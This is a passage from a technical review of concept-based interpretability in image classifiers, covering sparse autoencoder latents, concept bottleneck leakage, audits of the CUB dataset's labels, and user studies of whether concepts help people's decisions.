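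An autoencoder may also fail to match a human category because the dataset has too few examples of it. None of the four top images for "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to how few such birds CUB contains. Adding more photographs of these birds would show whether the autoencoder can learn the attribute. If a supervised probe reliably detects purple underparts in new images, the network represents them and the autoencoder has missed them. If the probe also fails, the cause may be the network, the labels or the small number of examples.

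To show that an unmatched latent represents a concept nobody labelled, researchers need to check that a name based on its top images also predicts its activity on new images, including images that activate it weakly and images that almost fit the name. Adding or removing the named property should switch the latent on or off, and a second training run should produce a similar latent. A latent that fails all of these tests is probably meaningless on its own, but it could still be part of a concept that several latents represent together. Researchers would have to test groups of latents to rule that out.

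## Concept bottlenecks trained on human labels: does the score mean what its name says?

People label a concept bottleneck's concepts before training starts, so nobody has to search for latents that match human categories. Recent bottlenecks predict about 95% of CUB's concept labels correctly. But a score that agrees with the labels may also carry information beyond the concept it is named for, or depend on the wrong part of the picture.

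### How the two halves learn

Koh and colleagues described three ways to train a bottleneck. In independent training, the concept encoder learns to predict the concept labels from images, while the classifier learns to predict the class from the true labels. The classifier receives the encoder's scores for the first time at test time. In sequential training, the encoder learns first and then stays fixed, and the classifier learns from its scores, including the wrong ones. In joint training, both halves learn at once by minimising

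class loss + λ × concept loss.

The class loss now changes the encoder too, pushing each concept score towards whatever value helps identify the class. A larger λ keeps the scores closer to the concept labels.

Scores can be soft or hard. A soft bottleneck gives the classifier a probability, such as 0.83 for "striped chest", while a hard one gives it only 1 or 0. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, a soft bottleneck classified 67.5% of CUB images correctly and a hard one 67.3%. On other datasets, hard scores reduced accuracy far more.

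Concept embedding models, which date from 2022, give the classifier much more than a score. For each concept, the encoder computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them in proportion to the concept's probability. The classifier receives the mixtures, which total 1,792 numbers for CUB's 112 concepts at 16 numbers per vector, while the user sees only the 112 probabilities. To correct a concept, the user sets its probability to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two vectors. That vector still depends on the image, so it can carry information besides the concept.

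### How a class leaks through a score

Suppose song sparrows and savannah sparrows both have striped chests, so the true value of the concept "striped chest" is 1 for both. A soft bottleneck gives every song sparrow a score of 0.9 and every savannah sparrow a score of 0.7. A classifier with a threshold of 0.8 then separates the two species perfectly. The explanation "song sparrow, because of a striped chest" is misleading, since savannah sparrows have striped chests too.

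The same leakage can make a correction harmful. If a user sees clear stripes on a savannah sparrow and correctly raises its stripe score from 0.7 to 1, the classifier changes its prediction from savannah sparrow to song sparrow, because it has learned that high scores mean song sparrows.

Alshami and colleagues measure this with concept-to-label leakage, a score that Parisini and colleagues proposed in 2025, before their work on concept frustration:

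CTL = max(0, I(c; y)/H(y) − I(c\*; y)/H(y)).

Here y is the class, c the predicted concept score and c\* the true concept label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, in bits, and I(c; y) is how many of those bits knowing the score removes. If the two sparrows are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. The true label is 1 for both sparrows, so it removes none of this uncertainty. The soft score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1/1 − 0/1 = 1, the maximum. Rounding both scores to 1 reduces the leakage to 0. If a tenth of each species received the other's score, the leakage would be about 0.53.

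Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, credits two 2021 papers with discovering leakage. One is *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, in which Margeloiu and colleagues traced concept scores back to the input. In the other, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft scores let the classifier exploit information about the class or about other concepts. For example, a "striped chest" score might contain information about wing colour, which is called inter-concept leakage.

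The CTL formula examines one concept at a time, so it misses information that only a combination of scores reveals. It also reveals little about hard scores on CUB, where each concept label usually depends only on the species. A yes-or-no score that is positive about as often as its label can't carry more information about the species than the label does, so its leakage is zero, even if the model predicts "striped chest" from the bird's head.

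### What CUB's labels can support

Much of the evidence on concept bottlenecks depends on the CUB dataset. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on these models published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB. It lists noisy, missing and subjective labels among the dataset's problems.

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of where accuracy on CUB comes from. They first compared the class-level labels, which Koh and colleagues had made by majority vote, with the original annotations of each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs. When they kept only the annotations that workers had marked as definite, they lost almost half the pairs, and agreement rose only to 84%.

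An annotator's label for a photograph can disagree with the class-level label because the bird's legs or tail are out of sight, while the class-level label still marks their colour as present. Another cause is that majority voting erases differences between males and females or between plumages. In almost two-thirds of the disagreements, the annotator had seen a concept that the class-level label marked as absent. The annotators also made mistakes. Some recorded body and tail features when the photograph showed only a head, and only one worker labelled each photograph.

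Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that reports what each photograph shows would match the class-level labels about 82% of the time, and that to reach 95% it must predict concepts that are typical of the species but not visible. They are probably right that a very high score requires predicting concepts that aren't visible, but 82% is too low a ceiling. The majority voting behind the class-level labels also removes some of the annotators' errors, so a perfect observer would agree with those labels more often than the annotators did. Indeed, bottlenecks trained on the per-image labels matched 84% of the class-level labels but only 80% of the per-image labels.

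Saralajew and colleagues next tested how well the concepts alone identify a species. They gave three kinds of classifier the annotators' yes-or-no labels for each photograph instead of the photograph itself. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time, whereas published bottlenecks often exceed 70%. The researchers excluded class-level labels because, with those labels, a classifier could look up each species from its list of concepts.

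They call 37.5% the centre of a "reference band", not an upper limit. The annotations contain errors, and a model can distinguish faint stripes from bold ones in the photograph, a difference that a yes-or-no label can't record. If a model reaches 70%, the source of the extra accuracy therefore needs explaining, but the score doesn't prove that the model uses the wrong evidence.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

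Some of the information may never appear in the concept scores. To test this, Saralajew and colleagues froze trained models and fitted a linear probe to predict the species from the scores alone. They compared a jointly trained bottleneck with a concept embedding model, using both kinds of label.

| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on soft scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on concept vectors |
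|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Joint bottleneck | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Concept embedding | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Joint bottleneck | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

The concept embedding model was 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate than a probe trained on its scores. A probe trained on its vectors recovered nearly all of the difference, so the missing information was in the vectors, which users don't see. The joint bottleneck's 3.6-point gap with class-level labels is harder to interpret, because its classifier receives only the scores. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because the classifier was trained together with the encoder, while the probe was trained afterward.

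With class-level labels, rounding the scores made almost no difference. Most of the information about the species was therefore in the pattern of 112 yes-or-no answers, rather than in the decimals as in the sparrow example. Using hard scores alone can't remove this information.

Saralajew and colleagues then identified four design choices that might let the species influence the scores: how much of the image each feature covers, whether the concepts share one image vector, whether a longer vector raises the scores, and whether the class loss changes the encoder. For the first, they replaced the usual image network with BagNets, whose features each depend on one small square of the 224-by-224-pixel image. A concept's score was the best match in any square.

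| Patch size in pixels | Share of picture | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of a probe on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Most or all | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 | 2.2% | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 | 0.6% | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 | 0.2% | 76.2% | 16% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside a local patch. The fall in species accuracy from 72% to 43%, while concept accuracy lost only five points, supports this. The later steps are more ambiguous, because a patch of 9 by 9 pixels is too small to show many shapes and patterns, and a model that detects concepts poorly will also identify fewer species. Changing the network may also have altered more than the patch size, as they acknowledge.

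The class loss had a clearer effect. When the 33-pixel model was trained jointly, the probe's accuracy at identifying species from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, but the scores' accuracy on the concepts themselves fell from 90% to 71%.

Giving all concepts one shared vector lowered both accuracies, apparently because the concepts competed for the same direction. In a separate test on a standard bottleneck, images with longer vectors tended to have more concepts with extreme scores. Forcing the image and concept vectors to a fixed length removed this effect, but cut species accuracy from 40% to 3%.

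### The head as a stand-in for the body

Each score in the 33-pixel model comes from a single patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could check which part of the bird it came from. They counted a score as well placed if the centre of its patch was within about 34 pixels of the named part. They included only concepts that were present and correctly predicted, and only parts that were visible.

| Named part | Well placed, class-level labels | Well placed, per-image labels |
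|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. Every photograph of a species has the same labels, so any feature that identifies the species also predicts all its concepts. On CUB, the head identifies species very well, and a 2% patch is enough for this shortcut. This model's scores give 43% accuracy, close to the 37.5% that the annotations support, but the scores contain partly different information.

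A second test blurred the part that a concept referred to. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, this lowered the concept's score by 0.44 on average, compared with about 0.08 for blurring a random region. Most of the effect came from heads. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.76, while blurring another part lowered the scores of its concepts by only 0.14.

Blurring the named part lowered the concept embedding model's scores, which run from 0 to 1, by only 0.034, compared with 0.017 for blurring a random region. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. The scores changed too little for a user to explain the new predictions from them. Jeon and colleagues' label-free bottlenecks also kept most of their scores when the named part was hidden, so the problem doesn't depend on who supplied the labels.

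The two models used different networks, image crops and score ranges, so Saralajew and colleagues compared blurred parts with random regions within each model rather than raw drops between models. They studied only CUB and didn't test what happens when users correct scores. Their results concern whether the score responds to the evidence the user inspects, which is a condition for useful correction.

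### Other bottlenecks and other pictures

In CBM-Bench, Alshami and colleagues extended the comparison to six bottlenecks trained on human labels. They added two datasets that mark the parts of objects, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. To test localisation, they used attribution methods to calculate what share of the evidence for a concept's score lay inside the marked region.

The shares were low. With Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, they were 26% to 40% on CUB, 11% to 17% on PartImageNet and 6% to 7% on Pascal-Part. A map spread evenly over the picture would score the region's share of the area, which is about 7% for the average part in PartImageNet, based on the benchmark's measurements. The models therefore did better than an even spread on PartImageNet, but on all three datasets most of the evidence lay outside the region.

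The results also depend on the attribution method. Guided Grad-CAM gave 53% to 68% on CUB. The methods also ranked the six models differently, with an average correlation between rankings of only 0.16 on CUB. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that localisation is generally weak than that one model localises better than another.

Attribute substitution tests a bottleneck without using attribution methods. The SUB test (Bader et al., 2025) uses synthetic bird images in which one attribute replaces another, such as a yellow breast in place of a white one. A bottleneck trained on CUB should detect the new attribute and stop predicting the old one.

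All six models failed, detecting the new attribute in 28% to 34% of the pictures and still predicting the removed one in 39% to 50%. Each model was therefore more likely to report the removed attribute than the new one. A model would make this mistake if it recognised the species from the rest of the bird and filled in that species' usual attributes. Alshami and colleagues, following Bader and colleagues, likewise suspect that the models memorise a list of concepts for each class. A model might also ignore the edited region, or do worse on synthetic pictures because it was trained on photographs, but neither alone would explain why it favours the removed attribute.

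### What hard scores cost

PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, such as "quadruped head" and "car body". Many classes have the same parts, so they can't be distinguished by these concepts alone. A classifier given the correct yes-or-no value for each concept reached only about 12% accuracy. The table compares three bottlenecks with hard scores, three with soft scores or vectors, and an ordinary network.

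| Dataset | Hard | Soft | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

On PartImageNet, the soft models were about 60 percentage points more accurate than the true concepts allow. The extra accuracy has to come from information other than which parts are present. The models' concept accuracy of 98% to 99% does not reveal this. It is also less impressive than it looks, because an average picture shows about three of the 40 parts, so a model that marked every part as absent would score 92%.

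The hard models had almost no measured leakage on any of the three datasets, but they were too inaccurate to use on PartImageNet. They lost no accuracy on CUB, because its class-level labels give each species its own list of concepts. How much accuracy hard scores lose thus depends mainly on whether the concepts are sufficient for the task. Giving the concept loss more weight reduced the soft models' leakage on PartImageNet but barely changed it on CUB.

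Hard scores had another advantage. Alshami and colleagues deleted concepts one at a time, starting with those that mattered most for the class, and averaged the accuracy across the deletions. On CUB, this average was 0.07 to 0.09 for the hard models, 0.10 for a plain soft bottleneck and 0.47 for the concept embedding model. If a model keeps most of its accuracy after losing its most important concepts, a short list of those concepts explains little of its prediction.

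In some label-free bottlenecks, the concepts may not constrain the prediction at all. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used random strings of letters as the concepts and still exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the development of concept embedding models, argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Most real concept sets are incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept in advance. If nobody labelled "scales", for example, a strict bottleneck can't recognise reptiles, so a useful model needs some information from the image that its concepts don't express.

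Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra part of the representation, r, must contain what the image x reveals about the class y beyond the concepts c:

I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c).

The information about each concept must also stay in a separate component, so that a correction can replace that component's value without destroying the extra information. The sparrow example fails this condition because the same number contains both the stripes and the species.

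To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that measures how well the model predicts the class after the true labels replace all its concept scores. The classifier then has to learn to use the corrected values, while the rest of the representation supplies the information they lack. Only the first condition follows mathematically from minimising this loss, and only under certain assumptions. For the second, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the hypothesis that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions.

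The main experiment used 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. One model had 22 concept scores plus 500 unlabelled units, so it had plenty of room for leakage. With the new loss term, it classified 73.3% of images correctly and detected the concepts about as well as an independently trained bottleneck, which classified 47.6% correctly. Correcting the model's concept scores improved its accuracy only with the new term. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two strict bottlenecks trained from different seeds (4.5).

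These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they are weaker evidence that the explanation is still good. The 500 unlabelled units raised accuracy by 26 percentage points, so they must often decide the prediction, even if few of them have weights among the five largest, because many small contributions can outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict bottleneck explains no more and is less accurate, and that a partial explanation is still useful. A partial explanation is useful if users know it is partial. On PartImageNet, two kinds of four-legged animal may get the same explanation, "head, body, feet and tail", which doesn't explain why the model chose one over the other.

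Espinosa Zarlenga measured both concept detection and correction with CUB's class-level labels, so neither measure can show whether the named scores are grounded. A model that infers a wing pattern from the head can still do well on detection. In the correction test, each correction supplies the value typical of the species, whether or not the photograph shows it. A real user would correct the scores by looking at the photograph, and the audit's annotators, who did this, disagreed with the class-level labels on 18% of pairs. If the named scores are not grounded, a benign leak elsewhere in the model wouldn't help.

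Espinosa Zarlenga and Saralajew and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be harmless when concepts are missing, and ask researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. But Espinosa Zarlenga calls CUB's 112 concepts complete because each species has its own list of class-level labels, while Saralajew and colleagues call them incomplete because the per-image labels support only 37.5% accuracy. Each description is right for one set of labels, but only the per-image labels record what someone saw in a particular photograph.

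### Proposed repairs

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* introduces a model that keeps hard scores but is meant to recover the accuracy they lose. The model first estimates which of several typical combinations of concepts an image belongs to, such as "black wings and a black body". If a user confirms the black wings, combinations that include them become more likely, and the score for a black body rises too. On CUB, the model raised species accuracy from 67.3% for an ordinary hard bottleneck to 72.4%, and concept accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1%. However, CUB's class-level labels give every bird of a species the same combination, so learning typical combinations may partly mean learning species, and the higher accuracy doesn't show that the scores depend on the right evidence.

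Per-image labels act more directly on the evidence behind the local scores, and they improved it in the audit's 33-pixel model. The share of well-placed scores rose from 18% to 46% for body concepts and from 21% to 39% for wings. On a stricter test, a score's patch was closer to the named part than to another part with the same kind of attribute only 57% of the time, up from 52%, where chance is 50%. A probe's accuracy at predicting species from the scores fell from 43% to 25%. The concept embedding model can also predict the class from information outside the scores, and it relied on that information more when trained with per-image labels. The gap between the model's own accuracy and the accuracy of its scores grew from 7 to 15 points.

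Labelling every image for every concept is also expensive. To test new designs, Skirzyński and colleagues instead generate pictures of robots with nine body parts, where a known rule decides each robot's type. Researchers can add label errors or hide a relevant concept to find out whether a failure comes from the labels or the model.

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose concepts users can inspect. A segmentation network cuts the picture into parts, and the model matches each part to one of a set of learned example images, or prototypes. Each prototype has a list of concepts, which the model assigns to the matching part. Users can see what "red" means in the model by looking at the prototypes that have "red" on their lists.

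Halfway through training, the method replaces each prototype with the most similar part of a real image, so that people can recognise it. The model also recomputes each prototype's internal code from its picture, which prevents the code from storing anything the picture doesn't show. If a prototype has the wrong concepts, a user can edit them, delete the prototype or add a new one, and a single change can correct several concepts for many images. Colamonaco and colleagues report that the method is about as accurate as leading bottlenecks and gives better results when users correct it.

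The method depends on how the picture is segmented into parts. A prototype of a chest can show that "striped chest" refers to stripes on chests. But Saralajew and colleagues point out that on CUB the model uses no segmentation network and treats the whole picture as one part. Each prototype is then a picture of an entire bird, and its list of concepts may only describe the species. The user can see which birds the model classifies as having striped chests, but not whether it used the chest region to classify them.

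## Do concepts help the people who use the model?

A study with people can test whether they see a common theme in a concept's examples, give the concept the same name, can predict the model's output from the concepts, and make better decisions with them. Agreement on a theme or name is evidence that a concept means something to people, and better predictions or decisions are evidence that it is useful, but neither guarantees the other. For example, everyone may recognise stripes in the images that activate a latent, even if that latent barely affects the model's prediction. Users may also make better decisions only because they can see the model's answer, which is usually right, so a test of usefulness needs a comparison group that sees the answer without the concepts.

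*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes a 2012 study of word vectors by Murphy and colleagues. The study compared a sparse code with one made by singular value decomposition (SVD), an older way of compressing data. The two codes predicted people's behaviour and brain activity about equally well, but in a test of how well people could interpret them, the sparse code scored 92% and the SVD code 46%.

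### Seeing a theme and naming it

In Ghorbani and colleagues' odd-one-out test, 30 participants did slightly better with automatically discovered concepts than with hand-labelled ones. In a second experiment, participants saw four segments of one discovered concept and four random segments from images of the same class. They chose the concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time, then described it in one word. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". On average, the two most common words covered 77% of the answers. People who see the same theme may still disagree about what it includes. Someone who reads "because of a person" would expect the concept to respond to an arm or a leg, which a face detector would not respond to.

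The scores are high partly because the method had already discarded the segments that least resembled the rest of their group. Participants also saw only a few examples of each concept, so we can infer little about less typical examples from their answers.

In a stricter test than rating how consistent the images look, people apply the theme to a new image, so their answers can be right or wrong. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a version by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which participants see nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then select the new image that fits the unit. The unit's score is the percentage of participants who choose correctly.

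Rao and colleagues used survey ratings to compare Discover-then-Name's latents with CLIP's own neurons, and found the latents more consistent. They circulated the survey internally and received 22 responses, covering 15 latents and nine neurons. For each one, respondents saw 12 top images from three datasets and the proposed name, and rated the images' consistency and the name's accuracy from 1 to 5.

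This design made a theme easier to find. Someone who sees the word "window" above 12 photographs will look for windows, so the two ratings are not independent. The neurons' names also came from a different naming method, which could have affected how consistent their images seemed. The survey covered 15 of 8,192 latents, so it supports a comparison of averages but not an estimate of how many latents people can recognise.

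In *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) repeated the work and confirmed its main ideas, though less strongly than the original paper had reported. Many active latents did not match their names. The researchers developed a better way to align latents with their names. Participants in a user study found the resulting concepts significantly easier to interpret, but the new model was slightly less accurate.

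User studies remain uncommon for images. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers very often evaluate vision autoencoders by reconstruction or sparsity instead. They adapted the automatic description score from text to images and checked it in a user survey. The usual measures of interpretability did not correlate with this score or with one another, so they are poor substitutes for user studies.

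For text, some evidence suggests that a language model can replace human judges in the description test. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on reducing splitting and absorption, three annotators repeated the test for 30 latents from Gemma-2-2B. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but this figure may overstate the agreement, because two judges can agree on most predictions simply by marking most texts as inactive. The correlation between the human and model scores was 0.74, which accounts for only about 55% of the variation in the scores.

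### How many concepts people can use

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested whether people could predict a model's output from its concepts. They recruited 125 online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each worker saw photographs of scenes and ticked the concepts on a list that were present. The interface used the ticks to calculate a score for each of four scene classes, and the worker then guessed which class the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

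| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the workers' ticks gave the model's class the highest score. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so all the explanations helped, but concepts had little or no advantage over examples and took longer to use. The task also favoured the concepts, because Ramaswamy and colleagues included only images for which the correct ticks led to the model's answer. Someone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%, but real explanations sometimes point to the wrong class even when the user recognises every concept.

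Workers then saw how often explanations of each length matched the model's prediction, and chose how many concepts they would want. Given five options, 82% of them chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying under 32. This limit rests more on preference and effort than on performance, because predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody tried the task with 64. But recognition fell by 15 percentage points between 8 and 32 concepts. A standard bottleneck for CUB has 112 concepts, well above the recommended limit.

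A short list can still contain poor concepts. An explanation such as "bedroom, because of a bed" suggests that the network detects the bed first and infers the bedroom from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is unlikely if beds are harder to detect than bedrooms. They trained linear classifiers to detect labelled concepts from a network's features, and compared how well these classifiers did with how well models recognised their own classes. They measured both with average precision, which is high if the images ranked highest contain the concept or class. They adjusted the scores as though every concept and class were equally rare.

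The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in scenes and 37.5% for the scene classes. On CUB, it was 2.3% for bird attributes and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five concepts in its explanation, which ranged from 9.6% for "screen door" to 39.9% for "toilet".

The adjustment makes common concepts look much harder to detect than they are in practice. Suppose a detector responds to 80% of birds with striped chests and wrongly responds to 5% of other birds. If a fifth of all birds have striped chests, 80% of its detections are right. If only one bird in 200 had them, fewer than 10% would be right. The classes had a further advantage because the networks had been trained to recognise them. The results are a good reason to doubt that a network recognises bedrooms by first detecting beds, but they don't show that it fails to detect beds.

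The explanation also depends on which labelled images the analyst uses. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier twice, using labels from two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. The explanation of "corn field" included the concept "dog" only with Pascal, where dogs appear in 12% of images, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k.

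When Ramaswamy and colleagues named 123 neurons using two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, about half the neurons got very different names (60 according to the paper's main text, 69 according to its appendix). One neuron was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The two datasets also produced nearly perpendicular concept activation vectors for the same concept, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, although each vector detected its concept well within its own dataset. A user who reads one of these explanations can't tell which parts come from the classifier and which from the choice of labelled images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to the classifier's training images.

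### Making decisions with six concepts

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether concepts improve decisions. Its review of earlier work found that most studies had asked whether people found concept explanations informative or easy to interpret, and few had measured how well people performed with a model's help. One exception found that concepts helped people learn two games, but it had only 15 participants per condition and did not let them change the concepts. A Blackjack experiment with 13 participants per condition gave some evidence that changing concepts helps, particularly when the model is often wrong, but it had no group without AI support.

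Bogani and colleagues analysed data from 363 participants who classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent and 342 who classified photographs of birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Each participant judged ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly, and received no feedback. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four levels of support: none, the model's label only, the label with concepts, or the label with concepts they could change.

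The bottleneck had six concepts for each task. The email concepts included time pressure, an operational tone and a request to reply, and the bird concepts included a striped chest, a white throat and a warm-coloured eyebrow. Each concept had a box that was blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if not. In the interactive version, clicking a box switched its concept on or off and updated the prediction.

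| Support | Emails, all | Birds, all | Birds the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

On the emails, all three kinds of AI support improved accuracy significantly over no support, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On the birds, both versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, while the label alone was not. However, a direct comparison found no significant difference between the versions with concepts and the label alone, so the results do not show that adding concepts was better. Most of the measured improvement came with the label, and the concepts added two to four percentage points, a difference that studies of this size could easily fail to detect.

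Concepts helped most clearly on emails that the model misclassified. Participants who saw the concepts but could not change them classified 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). The concepts may have helped people notice the model's mistakes.

The bird study did not repeat this result. Every participant saw eight correct predictions and two incorrect ones, so the averages in the table imply that people with fixed concepts got about half of the misclassified birds right, compared with about 70% for people without support. These estimates are rough, and Bogani and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups on these birds. Still, the estimates give no sign that seeing the concepts protected people from the model's mistakes. In an unfamiliar task, a list of plausible features may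 make a wrong answer more convincing.

### What people did with the controls

In both studies, about a third of the participants who could change the concepts never did so. The others were more likely to change a value if it was wrong, but most wrong values stayed unchanged. On the emails, participants changed 22% of the values that disagreed with the dataset's annotation and 9% of those that agreed. On the birds, the figures were 33% and 5%.

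Bogani and colleagues conclude that people intervene mainly when the model has misdetected a concept. The rates show only that people were more likely to change a wrong value than a correct one. Correct values usually outnumber wrong ones, so unless at least about 30% of the email values were wrong, most of the changes were to values that agreed with the annotation. This may help to explain why changing concepts didn't make people more accurate on emails (82% with a change and 83% without). Some of these changes may still have been reasonable, because whether an email has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion.

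In the bird task, participants were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. After Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never changed anything, accuracy with changeable concepts rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone (p = 0.049). But this compares the more active members of one group with everyone in the other. Bogani and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the same exclusion made no difference in the email task. This only partly answers the objection, because careful people may have gained more from inspecting a bird's chest than from debating an email's tone.

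Interactive concepts raised people's confidence in their answers about the birds from a median of 3 without support to 4, on a scale from 0 to 6. Confidence on the emails did not differ between the groups, and overall trust in the model did not differ in either study. But people who had changed concepts agreed less that the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only the label, with medians of 3.5 against 4 for the emails and 4 against 5 for the birds on a seven-point scale. Seeing the model misdetect a stripe may reduce trust, and some loss of trust was appropriate because the model was wrong on a fifth of the items.

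In the bird study, Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those who failed were in the group without support. They then assigned the last 151 recruits to whichever groups needed more people. The results were the same for the first 400, whom they had assigned at random. After the exclusions, the group without support was probably unusually attentive, which would make the model's benefit look smaller.

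### From six labelled concepts to thousands of latents

Several choices made these concepts easier to use than most. Each set of concepts was small, people had named and labelled them in advance, and each task had only two classes. For the birds, Bogani and colleagues selected photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the annotations by hand, which avoided the problems with CUB's species-level labels. They also trained the concept encoder without photographs of the two sparrow species and separately from the classifier. In a bottleneck with leakage, correcting a concept could have made the prediction worse.

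The results therefore can't be extended to a dictionary with thousands of latents. Someone using such a dictionary would have to find the relevant latents, rely on names that may be wrong, and decide whether a latent that seems mistaken has misfired or is misnamed.

Few studies have tested how people use learned concepts. One is a small pilot by Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their tool, SAEfarer, uses an autoencoder with 6,144 latents to explore a model that sorts news articles into four topics. It ranks the latents by how they relate to the model's predictions and errors. For example, a user who wants to know why the model mistakes technology articles for business ones can list the latents whose activating articles most often show that error.

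Five PhD students who already knew about sparse autoencoders explored the classifier for 30 minutes each and then gave feedback. They generally liked the tool and found the rankings helpful. But they could not interpret some latents, and other latents did not respond to test sentences as expected. This was partly because the tool showed only short extracts, while the rest of an article can also affect a latent's activation. One student thought the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". The sessions showed what the students found difficult, but they were open-ended and had no comparison group, so they could not show whether the latents helped the students understand the classifier.

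Reducing the number of latents would make checking them more practical. *AnyBottle* (2026) presents a method that keeps only the few dozen concepts a task needs. Software can then test each name, for example by editing an image's colour or shape to see which one the concept responds to. Doing this for a whole dictionary would be impractical. The paper still recommends that a person review the names. A reviewer who knows the subject can also notice when a correctly named concept is a bad reason for the prediction, such as a background that happens to appear with one class.

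A direct test of usefulness could repeat Bogani and colleagues' four conditions with a few dozen such latents. It would need one more group that sees the same names beside scores from a partly random dictionary. If that group decided just as well, the benefit would come from the names or the model's answer, not from what the autoencoder had learned.
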